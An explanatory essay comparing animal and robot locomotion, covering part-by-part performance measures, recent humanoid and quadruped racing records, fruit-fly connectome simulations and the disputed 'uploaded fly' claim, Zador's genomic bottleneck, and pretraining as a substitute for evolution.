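Machines lead on seven of the twelve measures and animals on three. Some of these leads depend on which steps are counted, as with the energy stored in fat. Fat holds 39.5 megajoules per kilogram, fat tissue is 87 percent fuel, and cells convert about 70 percent of the energy into ATP, the molecule that powers muscle. Burden and colleagues multiplied these figures to get 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of tissue. That is 31 to 35 times the battery figures in the supplement, although the review itself gives a 50-fold lead. But muscle turns only about 30 percent of the energy it receives into movement, while an electric motor can turn more than 90 percent. A kilogram of fat tissue therefore yields about 2 kilowatt-hours of movement and a kilogram of battery a little under 0.2,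 which reduces the lead to roughly 11-fold.

Motors' lead over muscles is also smaller than it looks, because no single motor achieves both the highest power and the highest torque. The highest power comes from bare motors that spin fast, and one such motor in the supplement produces only 14 newton-metres per kilogram. Gears raise the torque but add weight and waste energy. Three motors fitted with gears or screws, and with springs to soften impacts, delivered 94 to 426 watts per kilogram, which is close to the range for muscle. The one with the highest torque, used in a robotic ankle, produced 164 newton-metres per kilogram and 329 watts per kilogram. Human muscles produced 120 newton-metres per kilogram at the ankle and 117 watts per kilogram at the knee, so the robotic ankle is better on both measures, but by a factor of less than three.

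At insect size, the advantage partly shifts to muscle. Electric motors lose much of their torque and power at very small sizes, so tiny robots often use piezoelectric strips, which bend under voltage. The strips in HAMR-Jr, a robot that fits on a penny, produce 11 newton-metres per kilogram, compared with 10 to 60 for the muscles in a cockroach's hind leg.

Signals travel far faster along cables than along nerves, but it is doubtful how much this helps a runner. The supplement treats a standing body as a stick balanced on its end. If a controller receives an update every *d* seconds, it can keep the stick upright only if each update carries more than

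log₂(1 + *d*√(*g*/*l*)) bits,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the length of the leg. With an update every millisecond, this works out at about 32 bits a second for a cockroach's two-centimetre leg and 4.5 for a person's one-metre leg. The cockroach needs more because a short stick falls faster. A single nerve fibre can carry up to 1,000 bits a second, so even the cockroach has plenty to spare. A real runner has many joints and uneven ground to deal with, but the formula makes it less surprising that animals run well with slow nerves.

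The number of neurons is probably the least informative measure in the table. Burden and colleagues compared brains only with chips that imitate networks of spiking neurons, but most robots use ordinary processors. Animals also use their brains for much besides running. Burden cited a wasp that functions with fewer than 400 neurons and concluded that robots could do much more with less computing power if they had the right bodies and engineers knew how to use those bodies.

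### The case for integration

Animals do have some better parts than robots, so Burden and colleagues considered whether those could explain the gap. They imagined a cyborg that combined the best animal and robot parts, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspected that engineers still could not make it run like an animal. Engineers can already simulate runners with unbreakable frames, ideal motors and perfect information about their surroundings, and the team doubted that even these would be as agile or robust as real animals. By elimination, they concluded that animals have the advantage because of integration, meaning how well their parts work together.

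The researchers named four obstacles to better integration of a robot's parts. One is the lack of good measures of running, which engineers need to improve a design systematically. Another is trade-offs between parts. HAMR-Jr runs very fast for its size, but according to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*, it moves less well sideways or over bumps, while a cockroach can cross gravel and run up walls.

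The third obstacle is emergence, meaning that connected parts can behave in ways that none of them does alone. This can be useful, as when a spring between a motor and a joint absorbs shocks and makes the joint's force easier to control. But engineers often discover such effects, good or bad, only after assembling the parts. The last obstacle is the number of possible designs. A robot with 20 features and ten options for each could take 10^20 forms, far too many to try one by one.

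Burden and colleagues recommended that engineers develop small groups of parts together and then combine the groups. One of the team, Kaushik Jayaram, builds the robot CLARI this way, giving each leg its own motor, sensors and control circuit. Muscle is even more integrated, since it produces force, converts its own fuel and contains nerve endings that sense stretch.

The argument for integration has two weaknesses. Nobody has built or simulated the cyborg, so the claim that it would fail is an expert guess. The argument also relies on size and speed to compare controllers, and neither reflects how good a controller's program is. A robot with a cockroach's skill at choosing its next step might run far better with the same body and the same chips. Burden and colleagues count the lack of such a program as a failure of integration, but it could equally count as a missing part. The distinction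 matters because a better program can improve existing robots immediately, while a better-integrated body requires building new ones.

Burden and colleagues expected robots to outrun animals eventually. They estimated that animals had gone through 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations as robots, but thought robots were improving faster. Engineers can copy a good idea from any robot into any other, whereas a cheetah can't inherit an adaptation that helps a cockroach run.

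### Legged robots since the review

Straight-line speed has improved fastest. Before the review, *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* gave the top running speed of Atlas, one of the best humanoid robots of the time, as 2.5 metres a second. At Beijing's 2025 half marathon for humanoids, 21 robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026 a robot called D1, built by the phone maker Honor, finished the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner and almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

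Robots broke the sprint records in August 2026 at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that the best time for 100 metres dropped from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds in five days. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) gives the time for 400 metres.

| Distance | Robot | Robot's time | Average speed | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
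| 100 m | Tiangong Ultra (two legs) | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | Record: 9.58 s |
| 400 m | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | Record: 43.03 s |
| Half marathon | Honor D1 (two legs) | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s | Record: 57 min 20 s |
| Marathon | RAIBO2 (four legs) | 4 h 19 min 52 s | 2.7 m/s | Slightly faster than the average runner |

People are slow for animals of their size, so robots that outrun people may not outrun other animals. An ostrich, which is also large and runs on two legs, can reach about 19 metres a second. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) compares the top speeds of four-legged robots and mammals by body mass and reports that the robots are still slower. The races also did not test other parts of agility, such as sharp turns or movement through undergrowth.

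Range has improved mainly because robots waste less energy. RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, ran a full marathon on one charge in November 2024, and its designers published the details in *Nature* in September 2026. Krywko explains in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that the designers found about two thirds of a walking robot's energy turns into heat in the motors and their electronics, and the rest is lost to friction, slipping feet and hard footfalls. They made the legs lighter, used the saved weight for a bigger battery, chose motors that need less current, and trained the robot in simulation to put its feet down softly.

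RAIBO2 uses less energy than a human runner to move each kilogram of its body one metre. Its cost of transport, which is energy divided by the product of weight and distance, is 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a person. Its projected range of about 64 kilometres is no longer than Ranger's walk, but Ranger needed a smooth track, while RAIBO2 ran a road course with slopes of up to 10 degrees. Humanoids still have much shorter ranges, and those that raced in China needed several battery changes from a crew jogging alongside.

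RAIBO2 is good evidence for the importance of integration, because its designers got about three times the range of other four-legged robots by adjusting many parts to suit each other. The evidence from the half marathon is more mixed. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) reports that D1 could keep up its speed partly because pumps circulated water around its joint motors. Machines have a wide lead in motor power per kilogram, but that doesn't help over 21 kilometres if the motors overheat.

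Robustness has improved least, judging by the races. The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, a record that stood for one day, hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Dennis Hong, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone but thought it more important whether robots could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, and recover from mistakes. In the 2026 half marathon, one robot fell at the finish line and another hit a barrier.

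Many of these robots also depended on people to find their way. About 40 percent of the robots in the 2026 half marathon steered themselves, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026), and people controlled the rest remotely. One of the remotely controlled robots finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, ahead of D1, but the rules added 20 percent to its time, bringing it to almost 58 minutes. RAIBO2 had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so people took turns steering it. The robot kept its own balance, but a marathon runner also has to see where the road goes, and a wild animal has to find its way without a road.

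### Whole animals, single parts and the choice of measure

Evolution can therefore produce a better runner even where engineers have built better versions of most of the parts. Running robots had better parts than animals for decades without running better. We can't conclude that a robot will outrun a dog because its motors are powerful, or that its motors are weak because it falls. Compute matching has the same problem, because computing power is only one part among many.

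The choice of measure can affect a comparison as much as the choice between part and whole. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a comparison of the energy efficiency of nine flying machines and two animals, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross. Measured by distance travelled per unit of energy, the best animal was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine. When AI Impacts multiplied the distance by the flyer's mass, the best animal was 2 to 8 times as efficient.

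The two results differ because heavy things need more energy to stay up. In steady level flight, the energy needed for each metre is roughly

*mg* / (*η* × *L/D*),

where *m* is the flyer's mass, *η* is the fraction of its fuel energy that becomes thrust, and *L/D* is its lift-to-drag ratio. A monarch weighs about half a gram and a loaded jumbo jet nearly 400 tonnes, a difference of about 800 million times. The butterfly would use far less energy per metre even if its wings and muscles were much worse than the jet's wings and engines. Multiplying by mass removes this advantage, so the second measure is the better guide to the quality of the design.

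The comparison still isn't a pure test of design, because an albatross draws much of its propulsion from differences in wind speed above the sea, and neither measure counts the wind as energy used. Using the wind this way is a real skill, but an airliner on a timetable cannot make much use of it.

RAIBO2's advantage over human runners also depends on the measure, because cost of transport counts the robot's own weight as part of the load. For a delivery robot, energy per kilogram of cargo would be more relevant, and a heavy robot that carried little could do badly on that measure even with a very low cost of transport.

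## The fruit fly's nervous system copied into software

Engineers who build flying and running robots choose their own parts, so when a robot falls short of an animal, it is hard to tell which parts are responsible. Neuroscientists have tried a more direct approach by copying the animal's nervous system into software. The fruit fly is the best candidate among legged animals because biologists have mapped nearly all the neurons in its brain and nerve cord. If a copy of that wiring behaved like a fly, engineers could reproduce an insect's control of its body without first understanding how it works.

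### The size of the map

The FlyWire Consortium, a group of laboratories and volunteers, published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024. It worked from electron microscope images of thin slices of one female's brain. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, people corrected its mistakes, and another program located the synapses.

Published synapse counts vary a lot. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* puts the whole brain at about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million of them connect two of the map's 139,255 neurons. The rest presumably have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. Some accounts also give fewer neurons, probably because they use an earlier version of the map that had 127,978. Most of the cells missing from that version were light receptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome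 of Drosophila*.

A newer map adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, reports roughly 100 million synaptic connections in the fly. The project's summary, *The Brain-And-Nerve-Cord (BANC) Connectome* by Bates, Phelps and colleagues, reports about 160,000 neurons.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses |
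|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Part of an adult fly's brain | 20,000 | 14 million |
| Adult fly's whole brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons |
| Adult fly's brain and nerve cord (2026) | About 160,000 | About 100 million |

The nerve cord has only about 15,000 neurons, but they turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the new map as challenging the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally, because the map shows many local circuits working together. A model of the brain alone therefore omits much of the circuitry that controls the fly's movement.

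### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse passes a signal. Modellers usually treat the number of synapses between two neurons as a measure of the connection's strength. To decide whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, they rely on software that predicts from the images which chemical the sending neuron releases.

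Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a connectome lacks the electrical properties of individual neurons, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons communicate, and a body. The chemicals matter because a fly can respond differently to the same stimulus. Its response to sugar, for example, depends on how hungry it is.

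Flies also differ from each other. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the whole-brain map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even within one animal. In the mushroom body, which flies need for learning, one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other. Learning works largely by changing the strength of synapses, so a map that only counts them can't show what a particular fly had learned.

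### Running the wiring as a model

Two models from 2024 show how much can be learned from the wiring despite these gaps. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain with very simple neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that incoming signals raise or lower, depending on the number and type of synapses. The voltage leaks back towards a resting level over time, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The model leaves out differences in neuron shape and much of the neurons' chemistry.

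Shiu and colleagues could then switch on a group of sensory neurons, such as those that taste sugar, and see which other neurons became active. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), which is critical of later claims, calls it striking that the model predicted which neurons respond to a stimulus and identified the pathways behind feeding and grooming. Nobody had trained the model to produce these behaviours. But both are fairly fixed responses to a stimulus, so one would expect wiring to reveal more about them than about other behaviours.

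Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 types of cell and tens of thousands of neurons. They took the connections from the map and trained the network to detect motion to find the unknown quantities, such as the strength of each type of connection. The trained network's activity matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. So modellers may not need to measure every synapse if they know the wiring and what the circuit is for.

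That condition is hard to meet for a whole brain. A motion detector's purpose is fairly obvious, but a modeller would struggle to define a training task for a circuit that helps determine whether a fly eats, rests or courts.

### Simulated fly bodies

Other researchers started with the body. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly with an anatomically accurate outer skeleton. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains that the team recorded how real flies walk and fly and trained a neural network to copy the movements. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The virtual fly can follow complicated paths and use its eyes to steer in flight.

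A Swiss group built a similar model called NeuroMechFly from X-ray scans of a fly. The model has 87 joints and can walk, groom itself and navigate virtual environments. Its second version, from 2024, can also sense smells and use Lappalainen's model as its visual system.

Vaxenburg's controllers contained none of the fly's wiring. The flight controller was an ordinary network with three layers of 256 artificial neurons. A separate program supplied the basic wingbeat, and the network corrected it. This network and the tiny one that flew MIT's insect-sized robot both suggest that keeping a fly-shaped body steady on a given path does not take many neurons.

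### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating banana, next to an animation of activity in its brain. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism quoted a co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, as writing that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

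The company soon published a more modest account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its system combines Shiu's brain model with the NeuroMechFly body and repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
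3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Some set the fly's speed and direction, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers carry out the command, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

The brain model can therefore only send commands such as "go forward", and a controller already trained to walk coordinates the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, while the company used a handful and manually set how strongly each one affected the body. The company also conceded that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative", since it barely influenced the behaviour. The loop might also be too slow for some behaviours, since a real fruit fly begins to correct a tumble after 13 milliseconds, which is less time than the loop takes to complete one cycle.

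*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that three rules could have replaced the connectome and produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even random signals into something resembling behaviour. The foundation promotes research on brain emulation, so it had no reason to be hostile to the goal of uploading a fly.

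Some of the criticism came from people close to the company. Kenneth Hayworth, one of its advisers, said he had warned it not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg responded that uploading comes in degrees. But by that definition, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any other model that uses data about how neurons connect.

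The original brain model is better evidence than the video because experiments could contradict its predictions. The video included no comparison with the same body run with a different brain or without one.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released a comparison of this kind. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm about a millimetre long. They kept the worm's network fixed. A second network, trained with reinforcement learning, translated the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs, and the combined system learned to walk.

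A worm's brain can't contain instructions for moving six legs, so the trained network must have supplied most of the skill. Brunton and colleagues thought that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they had not tested this, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically. The trained network may have adapted a real rhythm from the worm's circuits to walking. If so, the method might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The experiment still shows that a simulated fly's ability to walk is not evidence of a working fly brain.

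The worm is also the longest-running test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce an animal. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published most of their connections in 1986. Researchers have since simulated parts of its behaviour. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) lists a model of how the worm's circuits produce the rhythm of crawling, and a larger model from 2024, BAAIWorm, that links the brain to a body and its surroundings. But one *eLife* reviewer described attempts to model the worm's nervous system and behaviour as "largely unsatisfying". Four decades after the diagram's publication, no one has built a virtual worm that does everything a real one does.

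Much the same information is missing for the worm as for the fly. The worm connectome that Brunton and colleagues used doesn't even record which connections excite and which inhibit. The worm has so few neurons that neither the size of the simulation nor the computing power it needs can explain the lack of success.

A larger brain might be easier to copy. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that in a network of 100 neurons each cell has its own job, so a modeller must get every one right, while in a network of 100,000 the cells are more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. This is somewhat plausible, since artificial networks tolerate a good deal of damage. Another commenter replied that errors in a brain model are not independent. If modellers overlook a chemical signal, they get every neuron that uses it wrong, and a tiny dose of LSD shows how much one chemical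 change can do to a large brain. Shiu's results fit the first commenter's view for simple responses, but nobody has tested a fly model on behaviour that depends heavily on mood or learning.

### Using the fly's wiring as a controller

A connectome might help engineers even if it can't reproduce the animal. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly's brain wiring as the structure of a neural network and trained it to move Vaxenburg's virtual body. At each step, every artificial neuron updates its state by the rule

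new state of *v* = *f*(Σ *W_vu* × state of *u*, properties of *v*),

where the sum runs over all neurons *u* that connect to *v*. The weight *W_vu* is the number of excitatory synapses from *u* to *v* minus the number of inhibitory ones, and it never changes. Training sets the function *f*, which all neurons share, and the individual properties of each neuron. It also sets two smaller networks that feed in the senses and convert the output into movements.

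Jin and colleagues trained the network to imitate one of Vaxenburg's controllers and then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way. One had the fly's connections shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, one had entirely random connections, and one was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable values. The table gives the average error in the walking fly's orientation, in degrees.

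| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The fly's wiring did best in every condition, and its error in the sharpest turn was 40 percent lower than the ordinary network's. It also learned to imitate the original controller faster. This is the best evidence so far that evolved wiring can be useful to a machine, because the comparison with shuffled wiring rules out the number of connections as the explanation. The alternatives did not use synapse counts, but Jin and colleagues report that the fly's wiring still did best when they removed its counts.

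It is less clear why the real wiring performed better. The map covers only the brain, while in a real fly the nerve cord coordinates the legs. In this model, a trained network converted the brain's output directly into 59 commands for the joints and sticky feet, so the wiring was used for a job it hadn't evolved to do. Shuffling also destroys general features of a brain, such as its matching left and right halves. If those features explain the advantage, an engineer could build them into a network without using a connectome.

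Despite this advantage, the fly's wiring takes more memory and more time per step than an ordinary network. The published comparison covers only walking. Jin and colleagues' network could also control flight, but like Vaxenburg's, it only corrected a ready-made wingbeat.

### Borrowing the layout of an insect's brain

Copying an insect's general plan is much easier than copying every connection. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes a controller with separate parts for sensing, heading, memory and command. Four smaller controllers, called stabilise, avoid, approach and explore, each produce a candidate movement, and another part weights the candidates. The design resembles Brooks's layered robots, except that training determines which behaviour takes over.

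Staples tested it in a simple two-dimensional world where an agent had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. It was compared with a recurrent network, which has a memory but no separate parts, and a feedforward network, which has no memory. All three were similar in size. The table shows each network's average score per episode after training, with the standard deviation across training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

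| Controller | Three runs | Six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | −515 ± 471 | −2,799 ± 964 |
| Recurrent | −987 ± 1,244 | −3,778 ± 628 |
| Feedforward | −2,880 ± 718 | −4,728 ± 772 |

The three-run experiment shows almost nothing about the difference between the modular and recurrent controllers. The modular one scored 472 points higher on average, but with so few runs and so much variation, the standard error of that difference is

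√(471²/3 + 1,244²/3) ≈ 770 points.

In the six-run experiment, the modular controller led the recurrent network by 979 points with a standard error of about 470, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its scores varied less than the recurrent network's in the first experiment but more in the second, so the experiments don't establish which is more reliable. The modular controller's lead over the feedforward network is clearer, but the feedforward network's training was unstable, and its lack of memory makes it a weak baseline for this task.

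All three controllers performed poorly. Under Staples's scoring rules, an agent loses 26 to 31 points for each step it spends within reach of the predator, so a score of −2,799 corresponds to roughly 90 to 110 such steps in an episode of at most 256. An agent that crashes into an obstacle loses 10 points and the episode ends, so driving straight into the nearest obstacle would probably have scored far better than any of the three did. At best, the experiment shows which design improves faster early in training.

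Staples found that the modular controller learned to give nearly all the weight to one of its four smaller controllers at a time. This could mean that it switched sensibly between avoiding and approaching, or that it almost always used the same smaller controller. Staples acknowledges that decisive choices aren't necessarily good ones and suggests ways to encourage different smaller controllers to take over in different situations.

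Marshall and Barron's advice to borrow more from animal brains therefore has some support, but not much. The fly's wiring improved walking in simulation, while Staples's result is inconclusive.

### What the simulations make easy

The virtual flies that walk and fly so well are given a path to follow. Vaxenburg's walking controller receives 741 numbers at each time step, and 455 of them describe the path the fly should take. Most of the rest are exact readings from the simulator, such as the angle and speed of each joint. A real fly has to choose its own route and estimate its movement from imperfect senses.

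The bodies are simplified too. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that most simulated animals have rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. A virtual fly also needs no power source. Researchers often can't measure how much force a muscle produces for a given signal, so they treat it as an adjustable value. The air around a beating wing is particularly hard to model.

These simulations show that an ordinary network can make a fly-shaped body walk and fly much like a real one when given the path and good sensory input. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a fly's behaviour, such as switching between feeding, courtship and escape, or changing its habits after a bad experience.

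The Carboncopies Foundation would judge a brain emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a real fly's, for example in the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. An engineer who wants a robot to fly like an insect doesn't need that match. Many fly neuroscientists expected a true upload to be decades away. That is poor evidence that insect-level control is equally distant, because most of the controllers for walking and flight in these simulations use no fly wiring.

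## Newborn animals and pretrained models: what evolution supplies in advance

The networks that move virtual flies need training before they can walk or fly, while a real fly can do both soon after it leaves its pupa. A colt can also walk within hours of birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions hatchling turtles, which head straight for the sea. Biologists call a behaviour innate if the animal did not learn it during its own life.

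Compared with animals like these, machine learning seems to waste experience. A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to become good at something. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. Measured from birth, a colt is extremely sample-efficient at walking. But its ancestors had been walking for more than 300 million years, and natural selection had favoured the ones that did it well. If that history counts as training, the colt isn't a fast learner, because it had very little left to learn when it was born.

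### Zador's case for innate behaviour

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour is innate. He began by comparing children with a program that answered questions about pictures, which had trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would need one labelled example every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many, yet most of what children see is unlabelled. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have some very powerful way of learning from unlabelled data.

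Zador thought that even this could not explain the colt, or a spider that can hunt from birth, because neither has had time to learn much. He proposed that the genome contains instructions for wiring a brain that already works. As evidence, he cited deer mice, among which closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

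He also explained why selection would favour innate skill. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and it can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults better. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

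Most behaviour is partly innate and partly learned. When rat pups leave the nest for the first time, cells in their brains immediately begin to form a map of the surroundings. The pups are born with the ability to make this map and learn its contents from experience.

Zador's argument is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals, and weaker for people, who, he accepts, may spend more time learning than any other animal.

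### What fits in a genome

If evolution supplies so much, the genome has to carry it from parent to offspring. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 nucleotides, the units of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits,

or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador compared this capacity with the length of a complete list of the brain's connections. In a brain of 10^11 neurons, it takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, to specify which neuron a synapse connects to. With 1,000 synapses per neuron there are 10^14 synapses, and the list needs

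10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of it were devoted to the brain. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, but even then the list is about 17,000 times too long to fit.

Human genes therefore can't specify each connection, only rules for making connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can wire a very large network. For instance, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Real brains also seem to reuse patterns, and the visual cortex is wired much like the auditory cortex.

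The bottleneck hardly exists for very small animals. Recording which of the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons connect to which takes about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The fruit fly is an intermediate case. Its brain map has 139,255 neurons, so specifying one takes about 17 bits, and listing the 54.5 million synapses between them takes about 900 million bits. That is less than three times the 360 million bits that the fly's genome of roughly 180 million nucleotides can hold. A fly's genes could therefore fix its wiring in far more detail than a person's can, which fits the finding that strong connections in one fly's brain were nearly always present in another's.

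Zador suspects the bottleneck is useful because it forces evolution to find general rules that work in many situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. This is weak evidence, since very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences and don't necessarily hold more useful information.

### An artificial genome

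Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small genome could produce a network that works from the start. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a large neural network as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome. They repeated these steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on a task.
2. Give each of its artificial neurons a label, and train the small network to predict the weight between any two neurons from their labels.
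3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions, which lose much of the detail.

At the end they tested the large network with the predicted weights and no further training, which corresponds to testing an animal at birth.

| Task | Values in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
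| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either task. The genome that produced 94 percent accuracy on digits had only 1,973 numbers. In the video game BeamRider, the large network still played almost perfectly from the start after about 3,500-fold compression.

These results support Zador's claim that a small genome can encode a lot of ability. They give less support to his claim that innate structure makes animals learn quickly. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with higher accuracy, but they then improved at the same rate as a network that had started from random weights and been trained to that accuracy.

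Inheritance sometimes sped up learning of a new task. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to move a simulated cheetah forwards and then increased gravity by 50 percent. The networks that had passed through the bottleneck adapted faster than ordinary trained ones. Without the bottleneck, networks had often learned tricks such as tumbling or sliding on the cheetah's back, which didn't work well in the new conditions. But a genome for reading digits slightly slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothes. Inheritance seems to help only if the new task is similar enough to the old one.

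The experiment's highest compression, about 3,500-fold, is far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be compressed more, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but they haven't tested anything near the size of a brain. The small network also learned directly from what the large one had learned. Animals can't write what they learn into their genes, so natural selection needs far more trials.

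### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning as the inner one. An artificial network that starts from random weights must get from training alone what an animal gets from both. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this process about as accurately as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

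The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applies a similar idea to language models. Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, then train it further on particular tasks, often with rewards. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution". His example was a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes. He argued that it would not get far if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Similarly, a network with random weights would not get far if trained with rewards, because it almost never does anything worth rewarding. Pretraining solves this problem for language models, as evolution did for the zebra.

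In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called language models "ghosts" because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet. He considers them a different kind of intelligence from animals, with a different starting point. Further training might make them more like animals, but he thinks they could also stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. If they do, a model's failure to do what a newborn zebra does is weak evidence of how advanced the model is.

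Patel, who conducted the interview, objected that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. He suggested that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks that during pretraining a model picks up facts and, separately, develops ways of solving problems and of learning from examples in its input. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and he would like to remove many of those facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

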